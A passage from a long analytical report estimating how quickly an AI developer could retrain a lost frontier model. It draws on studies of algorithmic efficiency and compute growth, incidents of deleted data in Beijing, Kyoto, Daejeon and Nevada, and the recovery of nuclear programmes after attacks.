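Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to use published models to estimate how fast the computation needed for a given performance falls. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and draw a line through those points. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to computation and release date. Both are short of data because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. The lines can rest on two or three models and give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out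 about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and needed about a fifth of the computation, which extrapolates to a 5¹²-fold reduction per year.

The best-known estimate uses the statistical method and is now mainly of historical interest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, falling to roughly a third each year. It covered only pre-training and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any time. Epoch AI mentions an argument that this assumption could have made the estimated rate of progress up to nine times too fast.

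Newer studies use more recent models and usually capture some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from a single capability score that combines many tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models to separate progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates. The main one tracks the computation needed to run a model rather than train it, so it is only indirect evidence here.

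The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper fitted trend lines to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at 13 levels of performance. The training compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
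|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with known capabilities | 20 (overall guess) | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 (best guess) | 2–50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

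The figure for Mertens and colleagues is converted from their result, a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes a similar guess from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the rate at a factor of about 4 a year in 2025. A single project could still differ from all these averages because, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out, developers keep some of their improvements secret.

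### Catching up with a known capability

MIRI's number is so high partly because it measures something easier than advancing the frontier. Followers know that a capability is within reach, and they can train on the leader's outputs. In an example from MIRI's full post, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the same developer's Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the computation to train.

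A commenter objected that some of the lines started from Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers may have used far more computation than they needed. Removing both models lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, so their inclusion explains little of the result. Two other objections are stronger. Newer models may be better trained for popular tests without being better at real work, and many "reason" at length before answering, which takes extra computation not included in the training figure.

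The faster rates may not apply to a project in case B, even though it is repeating its own work, because it has lost its teacher models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Using stored outputs or a borrowed teacher would probably save less computation.

Progress has also been fastest among weak models. Mertens and colleagues found that the computation major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell 50-fold in about two years. For the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. A project that has lost a frontier model should therefore probably plan on a factor closer to 3 than to 60.

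### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a factor of 3 may be too high. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10, while the older estimate implied a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

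The missing gains seem to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM when the target was easy and 29 times as efficient when it was harder. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 models gives an advantage of about 77 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and data made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

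Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as developers use more computation, which looks like a steady flow of new discoveries on a graph. A project repeating last year's run already used transformers, so its savings come only from what researchers have discovered since, and could be very small in some years. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used models of at most 29 million weights and the reconstruction extrapolates far beyond them. The reconstruction also leaves out most of the gains from better data and post-training.

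In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. The record fell from an initial 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds by early 2026, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes the AI system that set the later record. That is 28 times faster on the same hardware. But competitors can test an idea in minutes, while a frontier project gets very few attempts at full scale.

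### Growth in chips and computing power

The second growth rate is how fast the project's computing power has grown since it first trained the model. Better chips account for a small part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with most of the gain coming after mid-2024, when buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A project benefits only if it buys or rents the new chips.

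Leading developers have grown much faster than that by spending more. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Of the other large developers, only Google DeepMind came close:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
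|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power again in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

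A large run is easiest when its chips are in one place, so the size of the biggest data centre also matters. According to Epoch AI, that size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year.

Such growth will be hard to sustain, because the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*), and two companies can't outgrow the whole market for long. A factor of 3 a year seems reasonable for a leading developer now, but chips arrive in large batches, so a project could gain nothing for six months and then double its capacity.

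### The repeat-time formula

Let e be the yearly gain from better methods, g the yearly growth in available computing power and t the age of the lost model in years. Better methods divide the number of operations by e^t, and growth multiplies the speed at which the project can perform them by g^t. So

repeat time = original time / (e × g)^t

For a run that took 100 days, with e = 3 and no growth in computing power (g = 1), the repeat takes 76 days if the model is three months old and 33 days if it is a year old. If computing power also triples each year (g = 3), the times fall to 58 and 11 days. Only the product of e and g matters, so the table lists three values of that product. The last column combines Epoch AI's best guess for improvement in methods (e) with g = 3.

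| Age of lost model | e × g = 3 | e × g = 9 | e × g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91 days | 83 days | 75 days |
| 3 months | 76 days | 58 days | 43 days |
| 6 months | 58 days | 33 days | 18 days |
| 1 year | 33 days | 11 days | 3 days |

The saving is smallest for the newest model because methods and computing power have had little time to improve. That model also matters most, since it gives the project its lead and others may have nothing as good. A year-old model has usually been overtaken, and the project could replace much of what it did with an open model or a rival's product.

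The formula slightly overestimates how long it would take to repeat a new model's training run if t starts when training ends. The project settled the recipe before the run began, so when a 100-day run ends, its methods are already 100 days old. If the project kept improving its methods at a rate of e = 3 during the run, it could repeat the run in about 74 days, even with the same chips.

The formula is too optimistic for old models because training speed rises more slowly than the number of chips. In the earlier illustration for Llama 3.1, six times as many chips gave four times the speed. If the same pattern held, the 11 days for a year-old model would become about 14. Long reinforcement learning tasks and safety tests would add more time, so a three-day repeat of a frontier run is not believable.

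### Repeating the old recipe or using new methods

If the project repeats the old recipe exactly, e is 1 and only the growth in computing power shortens the run. With g = 3, an exact repeat of the three-month-old model's training run takes 76 days, and a run with new methods takes 58.

Repeating the original recipe exactly is safer than adding new methods because the recipe has already produced a good model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs but not in large ones. The gains from new methods can also overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate gains of several improvements predicted a 22-fold saving, but using them together gave only an 8-fold saving.

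Results also vary a lot within the same company. After allowing for release date and computation, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of that spread was probably deliberate, since a model specialised in one subject may do badly on a general test. But it suggests that even experienced developers can't be sure how well a new training recipe will work.

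The older the lost model, the more risk is worth taking on new methods to rebuild it. Suppose that a run with new methods either works or fails halfway through, and that after a failure the project goes back to the old recipe. With e = 3 and g = 3, new methods save time on average if their chance of failure is below about 16% for a one-month-old model, 39% for a three-month-old one and 80% for a year-old one. A project that has just lost its newest model should therefore usually repeat the old recipe.

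Some improvements carry little risk because they don't change the training recipe, so a project could adopt them and still train essentially the same model. The AI system in *Aster*, for example, took 1.6 seconds off the speedrun record by making the chips move data more efficiently and avoid repeating calculations.

### Skipping the lost model

The project might also train the lost model's successor instead of retraining the lost model. This example assumes the same growth rates and a successor that needs 100 days on all the project's chips.

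If the lost model was three months old, rebuilding it takes 58 days and delays the successor from day 100 to day 158. Skipping the rebuild avoids that delay, but the project waits 42 days longer for a model as good as the one it lost. If the lost model was a year old, rebuilding it delays the successor by only 11 days, while skipping the rebuild leaves the project without a model for 89 more days. Skipping is therefore most attractive when the project has lost its newest model and cares more about its schedule than about serving customers.

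The wait might be shorter in practice, because the project could post-train a checkpoint from the successor's training run as a temporary replacement. By day 58 in the first case, that run has used as much computation as the lost model's training did, after adjusting for better methods. A checkpoint from around that day would probably be somewhat weaker than the lost model, because developers choose a model's size and learning rates for the whole run rather than for stopping partway.

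A successor can need less computation than the model before it, as GPT-5 did after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI achieved this by doing more post-training on a smaller model. A company that had lost a model like GPT-4.5 might reasonably have trained one like GPT-5 instead of retraining the lost model. However, Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. A project that had planned to distill later models from the lost one could not skip retraining it so easily.

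## Reported cases of deleted models and research data

A few organisations have lost AI models or very large collections of data. None of them lost a frontier model, but their experience gives some idea of what happens in the first days and weeks after a loss.

### A department that lost all its files

The closest case took place in Beijing in September 2024. 张 and 张 (2026) reported it in the Legal Daily newspaper, in *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑*. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026) reprints a longer account from the Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecutors. Neither report names the company.

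The company's AI short-drama department had recently moved its files from an old computer cluster to a new one. On the afternoon of 3 September, an engineer from that department, whom the reports call Wang, logged in to the old cluster, entered a command to delete everything in a folder belonging to the AI games department, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes before operations staff traced and stopped it. It deleted about 5 terabytes an hour, so the games department would have kept most of its files if someone had noticed that evening.

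Wang claimed to have thought the old cluster was no longer in use. Prosecutors cited chat messages to argue that Wang had been using the company's chips for outside work and wanted to make room for another model. The court agreed and sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison.

The folder held all the games department's development files, including several models for rendering and for turning text into 3D objects, along with their training data. The department still had its staff and working chips, so its position resembled case C on a small scale. Training stopped at once, and use of the cluster's chips fell from full capacity to zero. The whole department dropped its other work to recover the data. After nearly 20 days it had restored "most" of the data according to the Legal Daily, and "the vast majority" according to the prosecutors' newspaper.

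Neither account explains how the department got its files back. It may have found copies on other machines or recovered the deleted files themselves. Engineers can often recover recently deleted files because deletion usually removes only the record of where a file is stored, and the contents remain until something else overwrites them. The prosecutors later advised the company to strengthen its backups, which suggests that it did not have a complete set.

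A third possibility is that the department retrained some of the models, but the company probably spent too little for it to have retrained many. An accounting firm found that the company had spent more than 160,000 yuan on wages and 40,000 yuan on computing, or about $28,000 in total. According to the prosecutors, the computing was used to recover data and restart training. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, 40,000 yuan buys roughly 1,900 to 3,700 chip-hours, which the cluster that trained Olmo 3 would use in less than four hours. Unless the lost models were very small, the department must have recovered most of them as files.

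The 20 days therefore mainly measure how long a small team needed to find and repair its files (the wage bill would cover about six people for that time at 40,000 yuan a month each). They are poor evidence of how long it would have taken to retrain the models. The audited sum also excludes the cost of the idle chips and the delay to the department's projects, so it probably understates the damage.

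### Which files had copies

Two other losses show more clearly how much depends on backups. In December 2021, the backup software on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted about 34 million research files over almost two days. The files totaled 77 terabytes, nearly as much as those in Beijing. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had sent out a faulty update, and a script meant to delete only old log files deleted nearly all old files, according to the news site The Stack. The company accepted full responsibility.

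According to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), the loss affected 14 research groups, and the university could not restore four of the groups' files from backup. The notice does not give those four groups' share of the lost data, or how long the other groups waited for their files.

The Kyoto script deleted only files that nobody had changed since 3 December, so the researchers kept their most recent work. A similar fault at an AI project would delete finished models and stored training data but not the latest checkpoints of a run in progress. In case A, by contrast, the project loses its newest model and keeps the older ones.

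The largest loss was in South Korea, where a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 while workers were moving batteries out of a machine room. The fire directly damaged 96 government computer systems. According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of them had backups, but G-Drive, an online drive where about 125,000 officials could keep their working files, did not.

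G-Drive held 858 terabytes, all of which the interior ministry judged permanently lost. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* quotes an official who said that the drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and, unlike other systems, had no backup. Ministries used it to different degrees, and the Ministry of Personnel Management, which had reportedly kept all its work there, suffered badly. But officials also filed documents for approval in a separate system, so the government believed that it still had the final versions of its reports. The permanent losses were mostly drafts, notes and other working material.

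An AI project might make the same choice about what to back up. Finished weights are easy to copy, but intermediate checkpoints, raw data and the results of old experiments take up far more space, and each file matters less. G-Drive's 858 terabytes would hold more than 20 resumable checkpoints of a model the size of Kimi K3. If a project limits its backups to save money, it will probably leave out files like these. A disaster could then leave its models intact but destroy much of the material its researchers use to plan the next model.

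### Restoring from backups takes time too

The Korean fire also interrupted hundreds of systems that had lost no data. Operators shut down the whole centre to protect the equipment, stopping 709 systems. The table shows how quickly they came back. The October figures are from Asia Business Daily, and the later ones are from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), an official review by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

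| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 6 | 110 of 647 | 17% |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 | 89% |
| 14 November | 49 | 693 of 709 | 98% |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 100% |

The government gave priority to the 40 most important systems, and Asia Business Daily reports that all of them were running again by the end of October. The table counts services rather than data, and the final total apparently includes G-Drive, whose files no longer exist.

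Staff could not restart any systems until they had repaired the cooling and the network, which took two days. Machines in a neighbouring room had not burned but were full of dust, and they had no power until 15 days after the fire. The cabinet did not approve the main budget for replacing burnt equipment until 21 October. An official at the data centre agency told the review that many systems had no standby site and no up-to-date second copy, so staff had to restore backups by hand and wait for new machines.

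*'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that officials used private messaging apps while their email system was down.

The government set aside about 178 billion won (roughly $125 million) in emergency funds and called in outside specialists, but buying, cleaning and testing equipment still took weeks, so a lack of money was probably not the main cause of the delay.

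In Daejeon, many undamaged machines were out of use for days or weeks because they shared a building with the damaged ones. This is useful evidence about case E, in which a project loses much of its compute as well as its models. Estimates for that case usually start from the number of surviving chips, but a project whose chips survived a fire or an explosion might also have to wait for power, cooling and cleaning before it could start training.

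In other respects, the Korean figures are too pessimistic for an AI developer. The centre ran hundreds of different systems for many ministries, some on equipment past its intended life, and government purchasing is slow. A large model is a single set of files that runs on fairly standard machines. If an intact copy survived, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about 20 minutes. The review recommends that South Korea run its most important systems at two centres at once, so that they can be restored within an hour of a disaster. A developer that serves its model from several sites already has a similar arrangement.

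The US state of Nevada restored all its affected services within 28 days of a cyberattack and paid no ransom. It recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to the Nevada Governor's Office in *Nevada completes 28 day recovery from statewide cyber incident*. Preparation seems to have helped, as the state had negotiated agreements with suppliers before the attack. Fifty employees worked an average of 84 hours of overtime, and the state committed $1.3 million to outside specialists, about six times the direct overtime wages.

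### What a frontier project could expect

These cases mostly concern restoring files, while a project that had lost every copy of its weights would have to recreate them. G-Drive's users and the four Kyoto groups lost their only copies of some files, but there is no record of whether they tried to redo the work or how long it took. The recovery times above therefore cannot replace an estimate based on training time.

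The cases illustrate how time can pass before retraining starts. In the thought experiment, the project begins rebuilding immediately, but a real project would not know on the first day that every copy was gone. Kyoto University at first feared that it had lost nearly 100 terabytes, and it was still correcting its figures 12 days after the deletion stopped. In South Korea, the official number of affected systems rose from 647 to 709 during October. A developer with copies in many places would have to check all of them, including those held by cloud companies and other partners.

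The search need not delay the rebuild much. In the earlier example for case B, pre-training and post-training together take 120 days. Suppose a search for surviving files takes 20 days. If the project does nothing else until the search is over, as the Beijing department did, and finds nothing, it recovers after 140 days. If it starts retraining on the first day while a few people search, it recovers after 120. Even when the search has a 50% chance of success, starting at once is better, with an average recovery time of 70 days instead of 80. The only drawback is up to 20 days of unnecessary computation if the search succeeds.

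In case C, the project would need the same staff to search for old data and to write new training code. Putting everyone on the search, as in Beijing, makes more sense in this case, because the chips would be mostly idle anyway without data and code.

Public cases are also an unusual sample. The Beijing deletion became widely known through a criminal case, which China's highest prosecuting body publicised 23 months after the event, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026). The other organisations were public bodies that had to explain what happened. Private developers have little reason to announce that they lost a model, and a loss that was repaired from a backup within hours is unlikely to be reported. The published recovery times could therefore be longer or shorter than typical.

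Accidents are a particularly weak guide to what a hostile state could do. The Kyoto script and the Daejeon fire destroyed whatever data they reached, and Wang apparently only wanted disk space. A state trying to set back a rival's project would presumably look for the backups too. The attack on Nevada was deliberate, but Nevada still recovered most of its data, so its 28-day recovery is not a good estimate of the delay when the backups are gone.

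An attacker can also do harm without deleting anything. In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost the company over $10 million. ByteDance called such figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models and commercial projects were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million, according to Mo and Goh of Reuters. An internal memo alleged that the intern had tampered with code, but neither the memo, as reported, nor the company's statement gives the length of any delay.

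If a project lost its weights to an attack, the possibility of such tampering would be another reason to delay retraining. Its code and data might look intact but contain changes that would spoil a new run. Checking them could take days or weeks, but a fault discovered halfway through a 90-day pre-training run could set the project back 45 days.

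## How nuclear programmes recovered after attack

States have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Their aftermath is probably the best record of what a large, secretive technical project does after an enemy wrecks part of it.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Iran enriched some of its uranium to 60%, while weapons typically use about 90%. A weapons programme consists of a plant, the material it has already made, and people who know how to run the plant and build a bomb. Attacks have affected these parts very differently.

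### The claim that knowledge cannot be bombed

Many officials and nuclear experts believe that a country keeps its nuclear knowledge even when an attack destroys its facilities. After American bombers struck Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, said that strikes alone could not destroy Iran's extensive nuclear knowledge, according to Kuwait Times. Western governments had already complained that Iran's experiments were giving it an "irreversible knowledge gain". In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told CBS that only a nuclear war could erase the programme (Washington Examiner's *Only nuclear war can destroy Iran’s nuclear ambitions, IAEA chief says*).

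Some people also argue that a country with the knowledge to rebuild will do so quickly. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association expected Iran to rebuild much faster than it had in the past, because its programme was more varied and it had researched more efficient ways of enriching uranium. Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran’s Nuclear Knowledge Can’t Be Bombed Away?* quotes Davenport's argument but questions the idea behind it.

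Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had answered this in a 2015 speech to the US Congress, saying that "nuclear know-how without nuclear infrastructure doesn’t get you very much". The Hudson Institute article that quotes the speech also cites Reuel Marc Gerecht, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who worried that strikes would achieve less as more Iranians learned to build advanced centrifuges. So even people who favoured an attack accepted that knowledge speeds up recovery. The disagreement is about how long a state with the knowledge but no working plant needs to recover.

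### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by up to 15 years. Reiter disputed this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), arguing that the raid caused no substantial delay and may have sped the programme up.

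Reiter argues, in part, that Iraq lost little of value. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and a bomb needs several kilograms. French technicians worked at the site every day and IAEA inspectors visited, so they would probably have noticed any attempt to make plutonium for a bomb. France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

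After the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison to work on a secret weapons programme, which Jafar eventually ran. By Reiter's account, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving the rest of the structure standing for quick repair.

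But France declined to rebuild Osirak. In 1985 Iraq began work on a secret replacement, planning to reuse parts from the old reactor, though the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment instead. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to have ready by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War of 1991 ended the effort.

The analyst Jeremy Tamsett saw this switch as evidence that the raid had worked, because enrichment brought supply and engineering problems that Iraq could not overcome. Reiter replied that Tamsett's assumed plutonium output of 25 kilograms a year was far too high, and that Iraq had not worked out how to design a bomb by 1991 anyway.

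*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays and that wartime strikes achieved less, often because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where to find them.

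Historians still disagree about how the Osirak raid affected Iraq's nuclear programme because nobody knows what Iraq would have done without it. Estimates of schedule slip for an AI project have the same problem, since they depend on what the project would otherwise have achieved. Recovery time is easier to establish because it ends when a new model matches the lost model's test scores.

Iraq was also a beginner in nuclear technology. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, argues that a state mastering advanced nuclear technology can rebuild faster than one that has only begun its research. A leading AI project would be more like the advanced state, since it has already trained the model it needs to replace.

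### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. According to The New York Times, the US government estimated in 2012 that the attack had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. But the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010, and the analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had done little lasting harm and may have helped Iran by revealing weaknesses it could fix.

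Both views could be partly right, because a plant can produce more than it did the year before and still fall well short of its plans. Iran also had spare centrifuges and the staff to install them, so it could recover from losing about a ninth of its machines.

### Iran since June 2025

The attacks of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the strikes affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and left 13 other declared facilities unharmed.

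Early estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially thought the strikes had set Iran back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). One source said Iran might restart its programme within one or two months, while Israel's early assessment was that Iran's ability to produce a bomb had been set back by years (The Times of Israel's *Israel believes Iranian program set back 'several years'*). Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated "many years", and the CIA's director reportedly agreed (CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*). In July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years, probably closer to two (Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*).

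US intelligence agencies later settled on an estimate in between, a delay of about six months. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year, Reuters reported in May 2026 in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, carried by the Miami Herald.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as recovery. Restarting a few surviving centrifuges could take weeks, while replacing everything the attacks destroyed could take years. Building a single nuclear bomb falls in between, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

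Most of that uranium probably survived. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The containers are about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move them without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels. Reuters concluded that slowing the programme significantly might require destroying or removing this uranium. It also reported that US officials had considered sending ground troops to get it.

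A researcher interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) in July said that Iran had built its programme with enough redundancy to survive an attack and could probably replace what it had lost within months. In a more cautious analysis published in June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected Iran to need entirely new facilities, but said it could rebuild its equipment for making uranium metal while restoring enrichment.

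There is little public sign of such a recovery 17 months after the strikes. Satellite images from July 2026 showed repairs at the Parchin military complex and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz itself (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*). In May 2026, US agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Steady rebuilding should have shortened that time, so Iran had probably made little progress or had made progress that the agencies could not detect.

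The second explanation is hard to rule out. IAEA inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, one day before the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot tell how many spare centrifuges Iran has.

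Iran has also had reasons to wait. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Israel hit several nuclear sites before a truce in April. President Trump has since repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026). In November, Iran refused to discuss inspections while such threats continued, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The thought experiment assumes that a project suffers a single loss and starts rebuilding at once, and neither is true of Iran. Iran's 17 months are therefore a poor estimate of how fast a state could rebuild if nobody interfered.

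### Programmes that did not come back

Syria seems never to have rebuilt the suspected reactor at al-Kibar that Israel bombed in 2007, and civil war began in the country four years later. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) argued that Israel was able to set back the Iraqi and Syrian programmes because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. Both countries also relied heavily on foreign suppliers, which can seriously hinder rebuilding, as France's refusal to help Iraq again after the Osirak raid shows. Iran depended less on other countries, had spread out its facilities and had the people to rebuild them fairly quickly.

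Other states gave up their programmes for political reasons while they still had the knowledge. South Africa dismantled its finished bombs around 1990, and Libya abandoned its programme in 2003. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran also stopped developing a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly continued parts of the effort. Recovery requires money and political will as well as knowledge. The AI project in the thought experiment has the money and the will to rebuild, so these cases are weak evidence about how long rebuilding would take.

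Attackers can also kill the people who have the knowledge. Israel killed more than a dozen leading Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can’t be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings had made an Iranian bomb much less certain to work as intended.

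It is hard to say how much the killings delayed Iran's programme, because the bombing happened in the same weeks and the published estimates do not separate the two. Iraq provides only weak evidence. Israeli agents may have killed three engineers working for its programme before the Osirak raid, and the programme still grew enormously afterwards. But those three might not have been among its most important people, whereas Saddam evidently thought Jafar was important enough to free from prison.

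### How weapons knowledge gets lost

Knowledge can also be lost without an attack. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, based partly on interviews with American designers. They found that designers relied heavily on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and from tests, and that documents could not fully replace it. If all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense become "uninvented". A later generation could still build them, but the work would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

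Britain's first bomb fits this argument. Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, so Britain knew that a bomb would work and knew a good deal about how to make one. It still took almost six years to get from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, about twice as long as the American wartime project. The case is imperfect evidence about tacit knowledge, though, because Britain also had to build its reactors and factories, with much less money.

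The United States later had trouble remaking a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that its factories had produced for the W76 warhead until 1989. When the government began refurbishing the warheads around 2000, it found that it had kept few records of the process, almost all of the staff who understood it had retired or left, and the old factory was gone. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2009 that the resulting problems had added $69 million to the planned cost and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

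According to a later account from Los Alamos, one reason for the trouble was that the new factory cleaned one of the raw materials more thoroughly than the old factory had, which removed an impurity that the final product needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a careful record of what they knew would have left it out.

An AI project could have a similar problem if its model had benefited from an accidental feature of the training data. Cleaning the data again with better software might remove that feature and make the model worse, with no obvious cause. This is another reason to keep the exact data files. A project in case C has lost them, and its staff could not describe a feature they had never noticed.

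However, the Americans tried to make Fogbank again more than ten years after they had stopped making it. An AI project would start rebuilding with people who had trained the lost model a few weeks or months earlier, unless it had lost those people too.

### Comparing the parts

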